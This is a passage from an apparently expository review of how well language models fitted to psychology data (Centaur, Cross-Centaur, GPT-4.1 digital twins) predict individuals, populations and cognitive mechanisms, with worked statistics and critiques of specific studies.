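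Finally, the researcher changes a condition and compares the shift in the model with the shift in people:

$$D = (M_2 - M_1) - (H_2 - H_1)$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the model's results under the old and new conditions, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the human results. Suppose making the two machines more alike lowers people's share of better choices from 80% to 60%. A model that goes from 70% to 50% gets both levels wrong but the effect right, so $D$ is zero. If a second model goes from 80% to 78%, it matches people exactly under the old condition but misses nearly the whole effect, and $D$ is 18 points. The first model is much more useful for planning an experiment. The model should not have been trained on human data from the new condition, which should preferably be more extreme than the conditions in the training data so that the model cannot predict the result by interpolation.

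This last step requires some real participants, though often not many. If everyone followed the policy in the slot-machine example, 30 people per condition with 100 plays each would be enough to measure the human shift to within about 5 percentage points. Real people differ, so a study needs either more participants or to have each person complete both conditions.

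## Testing whether it captures individuals and the spread between people

Suppose 100 people play ten rounds of a game in which they can cooperate with a partner or refuse. Half cooperate every time, and the other half never do. A model then simulates 100 players who each cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round.

| | Real people | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cooperative choices | 50% | 50% |
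| Standard deviation of that share between players | 50 points | 16 points |
| Players who make the same choice in all ten rounds | 100% | 0.2% |

The model matches the average exactly, but almost none of its players behaves like any of the real people. Its players all follow the same policy, so the 16-point spread between them is due to chance. A fine for refusing could therefore change the behaviour of every simulated player, even if it could change the behaviour of only half the real group.

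Nobody could tell the two groups apart after a single round, so a researcher with only one answer per person cannot detect this fault.

A model can also match the spread between people without being able to predict individuals. Suppose a model infers each player's type from their first choice. When it generates all the choices itself, it would produce the right mix of players who always cooperate and players who never do. But it could not predict which type a particular person is before they first choose. That would require information from outside the game, such as the person's behaviour in another task or a description of them.

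### Predicting one task from another

Asano and colleagues built Cross-Psych-101 to test whether behaviour in one task helps to predict behaviour in another. It contains 261,551 decisions by 591 people in 12 tasks. (Ten more people took part but kept their data out of the public release. The results below include them.) The team recruited fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for online studies. The tasks form four families:

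- Bandit: three slot-machine games with 2, 4 and 30 options.
- Tradeoff: gambles, money now or later, and a card game in which one bad card wipes out the round's winnings.
- Structure: learning categories, estimating a number from two cues, and picking the odd one out.
- Social: contributing to a common pot, dividing money with a stranger, and making and accepting offers.

Each person did all three tasks from two of the families, usually in a little over half an hour. To train Cross-Centaur, the team gave a model a person's record in a source task and had it predict the same person's choices in a target task. The loss is

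$$-\sum_t \ln p(c_t \mid \text{source task},\ \text{behaviour in it},\ \text{target task},\ h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the person's record in the target task up to choice $t$. Because the model also gets $h_t$, the source task should matter most for the first few choices, before the target task itself has revealed much about the person. An average over the whole task dilutes that benefit.

Asano and colleagues made their own "Centaur" by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Psych-101, rather than using the released 70-billion-parameter model. They then trained it further on Cross-Psych-101 to get Cross-Centaur. The untuned model in their comparison is the post-trained release of Qwen3-8B, although they label it "base". The table shows the NLL on people left out of training, for source tasks from the same family as the target task and from a different family.

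| Target family | Same family: Qwen | Centaur | Cross-Centaur | Other family: Qwen | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Tradeoff | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Structure | 0.836 | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Social | 1.160 | 1.171 | 1.127 | 1.208 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur has the best score throughout. Centaur does worse than untuned Qwen on the tradeoff and structure tasks, even though Psych-101 contains plenty of gambles and choices between money now and later. Training on pooled data can therefore hurt performance. The differences are much larger than the variation across training seeds.

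I would not apply this result to the released Centaur. The reproduction improved on untuned Qwen by only 0.028 on Psych-101 itself, while the original improved on Llama by 0.14. Asano and colleagues used a learning rate 25 times lower than the original's, which may explain why training changed the model so little.

Their other results also suggest the opposite. In a task-by-task comparison on held-out people, Centaur scores 0.41 on gambles and untuned Qwen scores 0.84. On choices between money now and money later, the scores are 0.27 and 1.13. The prompts or the scoring must have differed between the two comparisons, so it is uncertain whether the pooled training hurt performance, and by how much.

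### Using the wrong person's record

Cross-Centaur had trained on the 12 tasks and Centaur had not, so its lead could come from that training rather than from information about the person. To separate these explanations, Asano and colleagues replaced the source record with one from a different participant in the same task and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows how much this replacement raised Cross-Centaur's NLL, calculated from their scores.

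| Target family | Source is the same task | Source is a related task | Source is from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Giving the model a person's own record clearly helps when the record comes from the same family of tasks. In the tradeoff tasks, it raises the typical probability given to the person's actual choice from 42% to 45%. When the record comes from a different family, it makes almost no difference whose record the model gets. For bandits, the model did slightly better with no source record (0.745, where lower is better) than with the person's own record from another family (0.754).

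Cross-Centaur does use evidence about the particular participant, as Asano and colleagues conclude from their averages, but nearly all of the effect comes from the predictions in those averages that were made from the same task or related ones. Cross-Centaur's lead over Centaur between families, about 0.04 to 0.08, must therefore come from its training on these tasks and on similar people, rather than from evidence about the individual.

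Cross-Centaur lost most of its lead over Centaur when the team withheld a task entirely from the further training. It beat Centaur on nine of the 12 withheld tasks, and its average advantage across all 12 was about 0.006. It did worse than Centaur on gambles, picking the odd one out and dividing money.

### What the hidden states contain

A model might hold information about a person that its predictions barely reflect. Asano and colleagues tested for this by giving each model the source record and the description of the target task, then saving its final-layer activations. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the person was above or below the median on some tendency in the target task, such as willingness to take risks. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

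When predicting from one tradeoff task to another, the probe was right 75% of the time with Cross-Centaur's activations, compared with 54% for Centaur's and 53% for untuned Qwen's. This fits the mismatch test, where the tradeoff tasks also gained the most from a related task. When the source task came from another family, accuracy with Cross-Centaur's activations was 61% for bandit tasks, 48% for tradeoff tasks, 63% for structure tasks and 55% for social tasks. If the team tested the probes on the held-out fifth of participants, each figure is based on about 60 people and has a standard error of about 6 points, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

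In the two-armed bandit, the team also compared each person's regret (the points lost by not choosing the best option) with the regret implied by Cross-Centaur's predictions. The two correlated at 0.84, but the model's values varied less than people's, which shows that a model can rank people well and still understate how much they differ.

### Describing the person in words

Many researchers try to get individual behaviour from a language model without training it, by describing a person in the prompt (a persona). Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201. They put a short interview before each transcript, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. The interview also gave gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where the study had recorded them.

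The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from $d = -0.02$ to $d = 0.02$. It was just as small in the developmental experiments, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

The personal details may be redundant, since the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which are better evidence of how cautious someone is than their age. Scoring only the first choice, when there are no earlier ones, would test this. Alternatively, the details may be useful but the models cannot use them. Binz and colleagues only prompted these base and instruction-tuned models and did not train them on transcripts that included the details. Psych-201 has the data for such training.

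Summarising the person's behaviour doesn't necessarily help either. Asano and colleagues gave untuned Qwen a numerical summary of the person's tendencies, and with a related source task, its NLL on bandits rose from 0.90 to 1.78.

Personas can change a simulation's results without making them more accurate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ferrara (2026) simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game much like the one at the start of this section. Small changes in the format of the personas and the framing of the instructions shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change that had this effect in one model shifted the rate in another by only 1 point. More detailed personas are not always more reliable. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that they can push simulated answers in a politically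 progressive direction.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona built from as much information as possible about one real person. The largest test so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). It uses the *Twin-2K-500* dataset (Toubia, Gui and colleagues), in which over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. Peng and colleagues put each person's answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the same people and on their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news story or apply for a job.

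They scored accuracy as Kolluri and colleagues did, from the average error as a share of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| What GPT-4.1 was given | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
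| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Two and a half hours of questions per person improved the twins' accuracy by 0.014 over no personal information, and by almost nothing over 14 demographic facts. The correlation improved more, so the twins are somewhat better at ranking people than at predicting their actual answers. The correlation of 0.197 probably overstates how well the twins capture individuals. A model with no personal information reached 0.080, most likely because participants in different conditions got different versions of the questions, and their twins got the same versions.

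The weak correlation is partly due to the data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same 500 answers and on other participants' responses to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins, which had no responses to the new question, did about as well as that model did when trained on 180 people.

An earlier study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, had reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, not across people for each question. People tend to agree with the same statements and disagree with the same statements, so a model that gives every person the average answer to each question can do very well on the earlier study's measure, although it cannot tell any two people apart.

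### Too little variety and exaggerated groups

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation, one of five distortions they describe. Another is stereotyping, which Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one. In a study of fees and surcharges, for example, liberals supported regulation more than conservatives did, and the twins exaggerated the liberals' support.

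It may seem odd that twins are too similar to each other while groups of them are too different. But the total variance has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}$$

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. The real groups average 4.5 and 3.5, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulated groups average 5 and 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group. Adding the variance between groups to the variance within them gives a total of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 for the people and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the simulation. The gap between the groups is twice as large in the simulation, but the overall standard deviation is about 30% smaller.

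*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports a similar pattern in surveys, where synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Such a simulation is especially misleading for a researcher comparing two groups, because it produces clear differences with little noise.

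The twins showed three other distortions. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They were ideologically biased, trusting other people more and accepting hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did. They were also too rational and well informed, and answered questions about fees far more accurately than people did.

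### Which of these models were fitted

The main digital twins were given people's answers only in their prompts, although Scimex describes them as trained on those answers, so their failures are not direct evidence about fitted models. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and it did not significantly outperform the prompted version. It also became worse at following instructions, so they had to change the prompts to get answers in a consistent format.

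In an appendix, Peng and colleagues tested the released 70-billion-parameter Centaur on the same 19 studies. They gave Centaur and the original Llama either a summary of each person's answers or no personal information. Centaur was more accurate than Llama, but less accurate than GPT-4.1 with the same summaries. The summaries improved the correlations for both Centaur and Llama. Peng and colleagues suggest that Centaur was less accurate than GPT-4.1 because the studies were unlike its training data, presented several questions at once, and required it to use personal descriptions, which it had not been trained to do.

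This test provides little information about the spread of Centaur's answers, because the team always took the model's most likely answer instead of sampling answers according to their probabilities.

| Model | Fitted to human responses? | Information about the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Centaur | Yes, with people followed across tasks | Choices in another task | Helps within a family, hardly at all between families |
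| Models tested with personas on Psych-201 | No | Age, nationality, questionnaires and more | No useful gain |
| Main digital twins (GPT-4.1) | No | More than 500 answers | Average correlation of 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Yes, to the Twin-2K-500 answers | The same answers | No significant gain over prompting |
| Centaur (70 billion parameters) | Yes, to Psych-101 | Summary of the answers | More accurate than Llama, less than GPT-4.1 |

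Cross-Centaur is the only model here trained on data from the same people across tasks, and it provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use one person's behaviour across tasks. So far that evidence covers only closely related tasks.

### What to report for a claim about a population

A researcher who says that simulated participants represent a population should report the spread between people as well as the average. Some of the observed spread is chance. If each person makes $n$ independent choices and person $i$ picks an option with probability $p_i$, the variance of the observed rates is

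$$\text{Var}(\text{observed}) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n}$$

Only the first term reflects differences between people. In the cooperation game, the standard deviation across simulated players is 32% of that across real players, but all of it comes from the second term, which is chance. Comparing the raw standard deviations would therefore overstate how much the simulated players differ from each other. In learning tasks, where choices depend on each other, the chance term has to be estimated from fixed-policy simulations instead.

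For subgroups, the researcher should report the error in each group's average, the gap between groups and the spread within each group. The overall average can look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The volunteers in Psych-101 and Psych-201 were also not a representative sample of any population.

A simulation should also reproduce how people's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. Suppose that the half of people who never cooperate in the game also keep all the money in a second game, while the other half always share it. Half the population is then selfish in both games, but a simulation that gets each game right and treats them as independent would predict only 25%. A researcher can test for this by having each simulated person complete both tasks in one transcript, then comparing the correlation between tasks with the correlation in real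 people. Cross-Psych-101 provides the human data for this comparison for all 12 tasks.

People's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their individual scores. Test-retest reliability, $\rho$, is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If a score is a stable tendency plus independent noise, even perfect predictions of everyone's tendency would correlate with scores from a single occasion at only $\sqrt{\rho}$.

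This limit can be severe in short tasks. Suppose that people's true rates of choosing the riskier gamble average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 gambles each, as in Cross-Psych-101, the reliability is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.24/20} \approx 0.45$$

and the best possible correlation is 0.67. With 200 gambles, the reliability would be 0.89 and the best correlation 0.94. Two unreliable tasks also hide the link between them. If the true tendencies correlate at 0.4 and both tasks have a reliability of 0.45, the observed correlation is only about 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

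Researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which twins were 72% accurate, or 88% of the retest figure. This implies that people repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy. But random answers also score well on this measure. If they had been 63% accurate in that test, as they were in the 19 new studies, they would have scored 77%. The twins would then have covered only about half the distance between random answers and the retest figure.

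Cross-Psych-101 has no repeat sessions on another day, so the retest limit for its tasks is unknown. The weak transfer between task families could mean that the model misses real links, that the tasks measure people too imprecisely to reveal them, or that people who explore a lot in a bandit task are no more generous or patient than anyone else. Retesting some participants a few weeks later would help separate these explanations and show how much of the transfer within a family comes from mood or attention on the day.

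## What a good fit says about how people decide

Suppose that Anna and Ben are each playing a slot machine that pays 0 or 1. Anna keeps one number in her head, the machine's running value, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new payout. Ben remembers every payout, and before each play he works out a weighted sum in which older payouts count for less:

$$Q_n = 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,n-i}\, r_i$$

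If both start from zero, the two methods always give the same value. After payouts of 1, 0 and 1, Anna's number moves to 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.181, and Ben's sum is 0.081 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.181. If they also turn values into choices in the same way, no record of their choices, however long, can show who used which method. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

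An experimenter could still distinguish Anna from Ben by giving them new information instead of recording more choices. After fifty plays, she could tell both players that one early payout was a mistake and should have been 0. Ben can correct his sum, but Anna can't make the correction because she kept no record of how much that payout contributed.

Centaur has every payout in its prompt, so it could predict Anna perfectly with a method like Ben's. Its NLL would then be as good as any model's, but a psychologist who took Centaur as a description of how Anna learns would be wrong.

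### A step towards a theory, or away from one

Binz and colleagues argue that psychology needs a theory of the whole mind, and that a model able to predict behaviour in any domain is an important step towards one. They end their article by describing the next step as translating Centaur into a unified theory, and they don't say that the model is already that theory.

Pirolli and co-authors share the goal but think Centaur leads away from it. They work in the tradition of Allen Newell, who called for unified theories of cognition. The best-known attempts, Soar and ACT-R, are computer models with explicit mechanisms for processes such as memory and learning. Centaur includes no such mechanisms, so in their view better predictions would not bring it closer to a theory.

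Their most persuasive argument is that a theory should rule some results out. No serious theory of cognition allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better recall of long lists than of short ones, but Pirolli and co-authors expect that Centaur could fit such data as readily as real data. The experiment in which GPT-4o learned randomly drawn preferences suggests that they are right about the training method. A theory that rules results out can also be informative when it fails. For example, when Dezfouli and colleagues found that people were less likely to repeat a press that had just won, they knew which assumption of the standard learning models to doubt.

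This is why the comment is titled "Not Even Wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. If Centaur predicted no better than chance, the cause could be the training data, the fine-tuning method, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, none of which is a claim about the mind. Centaur's predictions can still be wrong, as they were for card sorting. Researchers can learn from such failures where not to use Centaur, but they learn little about people.

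Their argument that the model's size makes a good fit unsurprising is weaker. They calculate that the model has 7,000 parameters for every recorded choice, but fine-tuning adjusted only about 100 million parameters, or roughly ten per choice, and the tests on new participants guard against simple memorisation.

The two sides also disagree about Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of the mind, which include learning from the environment and working in real time. The Centaur team says its model is the first to meet most of them. Pirolli and co-authors reply that this credits the finished model with abilities of the training process. The model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it can then take in new information only through its prompt.

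Centaur can still be used to predict behaviour, even if it doesn't model how people decide. As Namazova and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. Oh and Gobet accept that their own models have the same limit, and offer them as estimates of how predictable people are.

### Good scores by a route closed to people

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like process from human-like output. To show that this inference is unsafe, the LAPITHS team tried to match Centaur's score on the two-step task using five general-purpose language models, without fine-tuning them on human choices. Each model got instructions and a file it could consult. The team asked for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the human one.

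| Predictor | NLL |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed from the file | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed from the file | 0.688 |
| Guessing | 0.693 |

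The team concludes that a human-like fit on this task is not unique to Centaur, but acknowledges that the scores are not directly comparable. Centaur's score comes from its probabilities for 9,702 responses, while the other models' scores come from counting repeated answers at a setting meant to make a model answer the same way every time. The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not significant (p = 0.095), but this doesn't show that the two are equally good.

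A bigger problem is that the file listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, and participants learned this only after choosing. Without the current trial's rewards, the two models that the team retested did barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can predict human choices as Centaur does. But it supports the LAPITHS team's broader point, because these models predicted human choices well by using information that participants did not have when they chose.

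The team also scores Centaur on a checklist called the Minimal Cognitive Grid. For the two-step task, the checklist takes four requirements from research on human learning:

- adjusting values a little after each outcome
- working out a spaceship's value from where it is likely to fly
- remembering the first choice until the reward arrives
- having a memory of limited capacity

Centaur meets only the requirement to remember the first choice. It scores 0.17 out of 1 for sharing mechanisms with people and 0.96 for matching their performance. Its overall score, which also counts the range of abilities it covers, is 0.42.

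The low score for mechanisms is less informative than it looks. Centaur fails the requirement to adjust values because its weights stay fixed during a session, but its predictions can still change after each payout, and the checklist does not cover how that happens. It fails the planning requirement because nobody built a planning mechanism into it, but training could have produced one. The requirements also come from the standard theory of the task, so the standard learning model automatically meets the ones about values and planning, whether or not the theory is true of people.

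### What a model learns from human answers

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from a good fit. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which people learned a made-up word, such as "wudsy", from examples of objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The hidden rule for the word could be simple, such as "blue or small", or depend on the other objects, such as "same shape as a yellow object". About 22 people tried to learn each of the 112 rules.

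Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B to predict the share of people who would call each object wudsy. On new sequences of objects, it explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than the best existing model, which combines explicit logical rules with Bayesian inference. A control version, trained on the correct answers instead of the human ones, got more answers right but explained only 57.6% of the variance. The model trained on human answers had therefore learned something about people's mistakes as well as about the rules.

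Loo and colleagues write that it is "hard to know what the LLM learns when tuning to human responses". To test whether the model had learned a separate trick for each rule, they trained another version without 20 of the rules. It predicted people's answers to those 20 about as well as the version trained on all of them. But fine-tuning made almost no difference on two rules about majority and minority colours, an idea absent from the other rules. So what the model learned carried over to new combinations of familiar ideas, but not to a new idea. Loo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning made the model's expectations about which rules are probable more like people's.

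They also conclude that the fine-tuned model carries out computations similar to people's. They argue that psychologists drew the same conclusion about the Bayesian models when those fitted well, so language models deserve equal treatment. Equal treatment is fair, but it could just as well mean trusting the Bayesian models less.

Another of their experiments shows why. They asked GPT-4 to sort the objects and state the rule it was using. On the simpler rules it was about as accurate as people (93.4% against 93.2%), but its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44% of the time, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. Rules that are equivalent in the experiment can also differ outside it. When the rule was "not circle", GPT-4 gave "triangle or rectangle", which picks out the same objects because the experiment had only three shapes. Showing people a star would reveal which of the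 two rules they had learned.

### Brain scans

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activations with brain activity, which it had never been trained to predict. In one dataset, people did the two-step task in a scanner. For each person and brain region, the team fitted a regression on two blocks of scans to predict the region's activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's did.

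The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. This area controls the right hand, which participants used to press the buttons, and the team suggests that Centaur may do well there because it is good at predicting choices. A model that knows which button someone will press can predict some of the activity involved in pressing it, even if it reached the choice differently. Pirolli and co-authors object to the whole analysis on similar grounds, arguing that the brain and the model both have to track the task, so some correlation between them is expected even if they work differently.

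In the other dataset, which did not involve decisions, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences, and the team predicted activity in the brain's language areas. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.007 on average across the network's layers (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the gain was not significant in any single layer. If Llama's correlation were 0.300, Centaur's would be 0.307, and the variance explained would rise from 9.0% to 9.4%. The interval may be too narrow, because the layers belong to the same networks and were tested on the same five people, so they are not independent evidence.

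The team used the sentences mainly to check that training on experiments had not weakened the match between Llama's activations and the brain. The result suggests that it had not, but provides very little evidence that Centaur processes language in a more human way than Llama does.

The LAPITHS team got much higher correlations with a cruder method. They showed language models an example of brain activity in 14 regions during the two-step task and had them write out values for each decision. The models' values correlated with people's at between 0.86 and 0.93, while Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37. But the two figures measure different things. The LAPITHS figure measures how well a model reproduces the pattern across regions on a given decision. If the same regions are always the most active, copying the example gives a high correlation without predicting any change from one decision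 to the next. The team acknowledges that copying may explain part of the result. Any correlation with brain activity should therefore be compared with that of a trivial predictor, such as one that copies an example.

### What could tell mechanisms apart

The experimenter who corrected an early payout could tell Anna from Ben because the correction affects their methods differently. Psychologists use the same approach with real participants. Research that the LAPITHS team cites found that people plan less and rely more on habit in the two-step task when something else takes up their working memory. A theory in which planning needs working memory predicts this before anyone runs the experiment. A researcher can state in Centaur's prompt that the participant is also memorising digits, but this doesn't use up any of the model's own memory. Centaur could predict the effect correctly only if its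 training data contained something similar.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have argued since 2023 that claims about human-like neural networks need severe tests. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* describes the principle they borrow, that a claim gains support only from a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Predicting the next choice in a familiar experiment is not a severe test of claims about mechanism, because a model that shares no mechanism with people can easily pass it.

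Whether a model shares human limits on memory and time is also evidence of whether it decides as people do. Centaur's recall of 256 digits counts against it, and its link with response times is only weak support. The LAPITHS paper points out that this link rests on how evenly Centaur spreads its probability across the options, which is calculated from the choice probabilities alone. The link is therefore not independent evidence about how long a decision takes, and Centaur does not compute for longer when the choice is hard. In some cognitive models, by contrast, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so a single mechanism produces both the choice and the time it takes.

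Pirolli and co-authors also ask whether people would behave the same way if they did the text version of an experiment. In the go/no-go task, participants saw colours flash up on a screen, while Centaur receives the words "colour1" and "colour2". If people made different mistakes when reading the words than when seeing the colours, Centaur could not be matching the original data by doing the text version as a person would.

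Researchers can also search a fitted model's activations for a running value like Anna's. Finding one would not show that the model uses it, because a network can contain information that its choices don't reflect, as LLaMA did in the 2023 forerunner of Centaur. The researchers would have to raise the value artificially and check that the model then chose the corresponding machine more often, by about the amount a learning model predicts. This would establish a mechanism in the model, but an experiment would have to test whether people share it. Oh and Gobet see reason to look inside fitted models, since other networks trained on behaviour have recovered known structures of memory, as well as planning mechanisms with counterparts in the brain.

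### Using the model to find what a theory misses

A fitted model can help psychologists explain behaviour even if it explains nothing by itself. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed the method in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimisation. A psychologist who wants to improve a theory could look at the choices it predicts worst, but many of those are slips or whims that no theory could predict. The method therefore compares the theory with a flexible reference model, choice by choice:

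$$\text{regret}_t = \ln p_{\text{reference}}(c_t \mid h_t) - \ln p_{\text{theory}}(c_t \mid h_t)$$

If someone hits the wrong key and the theory and the reference model both gave that key a probability of 5%, the regret is zero. If the theory gave a choice 5% and the reference model gave it 90%, the regret is $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$, and the theory is missing something that made the choice predictable.

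Binz and colleagues tried this on the experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, rate each product as positive or negative. The original study considered three strategies. People might add up the ratings after weighting each by the expert's accuracy, count the positive ratings, or follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently.

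The team first asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' behaviour. It suggested, among other things, that people count positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. Written as a formal model, this rule fit the data better than all three original strategies, with an AIC of 181.7 (lower is better). Centaur's AIC was 72.5, which means that much of what people did was predictable but not captured by the rule.

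The team then picked out the ten choices with the highest regret. In each case, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but one that a more accurate expert had rated positively. For example, people chose a product that only the best expert liked over one that the second and third experts both liked. The DeepSeek rule predicts the opposite. The team concluded that people don't switch so strictly between counting and following the best expert, and replaced the switch with a blend. The weights on the four experts become

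$$w = \sigma\,(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18) + (1-\sigma)\,(1, 1, 1, 1)$$

where each person has their own $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ the person only counts ratings, and at $\sigma = 1$ they follow the best expert who distinguishes the products. This model reached an AIC of 71.7, level with Centaur. Unlike Centaur, it is a model that a psychologist can read, and the team found it by inspecting ten choices.

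The team's interpretation of the final model goes further than the data allow. It says that people combine rules of thumb instead of weighting and adding the ratings. But the blend is itself a weighted sum, with weights $1$, $1-\sigma/2$, $1-3\sigma/4$ and $1-7\sigma/8$. In the example, it favours the best expert's product when

$$1 > (1-\sigma/2) + (1-3\sigma/4)$$

which means when $\sigma$ is above 0.8. The original weighting strategy had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so it always favours the other product. The choices therefore count against those particular weights. They can't distinguish someone who mixes two rules of thumb from someone who adds up the ratings and trusts the best expert far more than the rest, any more than they could distinguish Anna from Ben.

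The method also depends on the reference model. If Centaur misses a pattern, the regret for those choices will be low and the theory will look complete. Binz and colleagues say Centaur makes the method practical for small studies like this one, which had fewer than 100 participants, because researchers don't need to collect a large dataset first. But Centaur had trained on other people from the same experiment, so the example does not show that it would be a good reference for a new one. The team also used the same participants to find the high-regret choices and to score the final model. A fairer test would use new participants and more problems in which the best expert disagrees with the next two.

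## Using simulated choices to draw conclusions about people

A researcher wants to know how much of $10 American adults would share with a stranger, and has a model that can play the sharing game thousands of times for almost nothing. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, compare three ways of using such a model:

- **Validate, then simulate.** The researcher checks the model against published sharing games and then trusts its answer for the new one.
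- **Simulate, then validate.** The researcher tries many versions of the game on the model and runs only the most promising ones with people.
- **Statistical calibration.** The researcher recruits a modest number of people, has the model predict their answers and those of many others, and uses its errors on the recruits to correct the rest.

Hullman and colleagues think simulation is useful for exploring ideas. For confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, they accept only calibration, because a good match on old experiments doesn't guarantee a good match on a new one. They think some claims go too far, for example the Centaur team's statement that its model can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

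### When simulated people can replace real ones

Replacing people outright is valid under two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from an econometric analysis by Ludwig and co-authors.

One condition is that there is no training leakage, meaning the model has not read the scenarios during training. The researcher therefore has to know what text the model was trained on or use experiments newer than that text.

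A researcher can avoid this condition by defining a finite set of scenarios, for example every combination of four group sizes and ten amounts of money, and collecting human answers for a random sample of them. Manning and Horton did this, using half of the sample to choose the best prompts and the other half to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but not to scenarios outside the set.

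The other condition is that the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. For an average, the errors have to cancel out. For a difference between two conditions, the average error has to be the same in both. In a regression of the outcome on a single variable $Z$, such as political affiliation, the model's errors $\varepsilon$ shift the estimated coefficient by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

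so even small errors matter if they are related to $Z$. A researcher can check this only with human answers to the same question, and anyone who has enough of those no longer needs the substitute.

### Why 90% accuracy is not enough

Suppose that 50% of people choose a gamble under the old instructions and 60% under the new ones. A model correctly predicts the choices of 90% of the people who gamble and 90% of the people who don't. It predicts that 50% will gamble under the old instructions and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58% under the new ones. The estimated effect is 8 percentage points, when the true effect is 10.

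Simulating more people makes the usual 95% confidence interval less likely to contain the true effect. The interval contains it about 85% of the time with 1,000 simulated people per condition, but only 19% of the time with 10,000, because the interval becomes much narrower while staying centred on 8.

Mistakes distort the estimated effect more when they go in opposite directions in the two conditions. For example, 50% of people might gamble under the old instructions and 60% under the new ones. A model that wrongly predicts that another 10% of people will gamble under the old instructions, and that 10% won't under the new ones, is still 90% accurate in both conditions. But it predicts rates of 60% and 50%, which reverses the effect.

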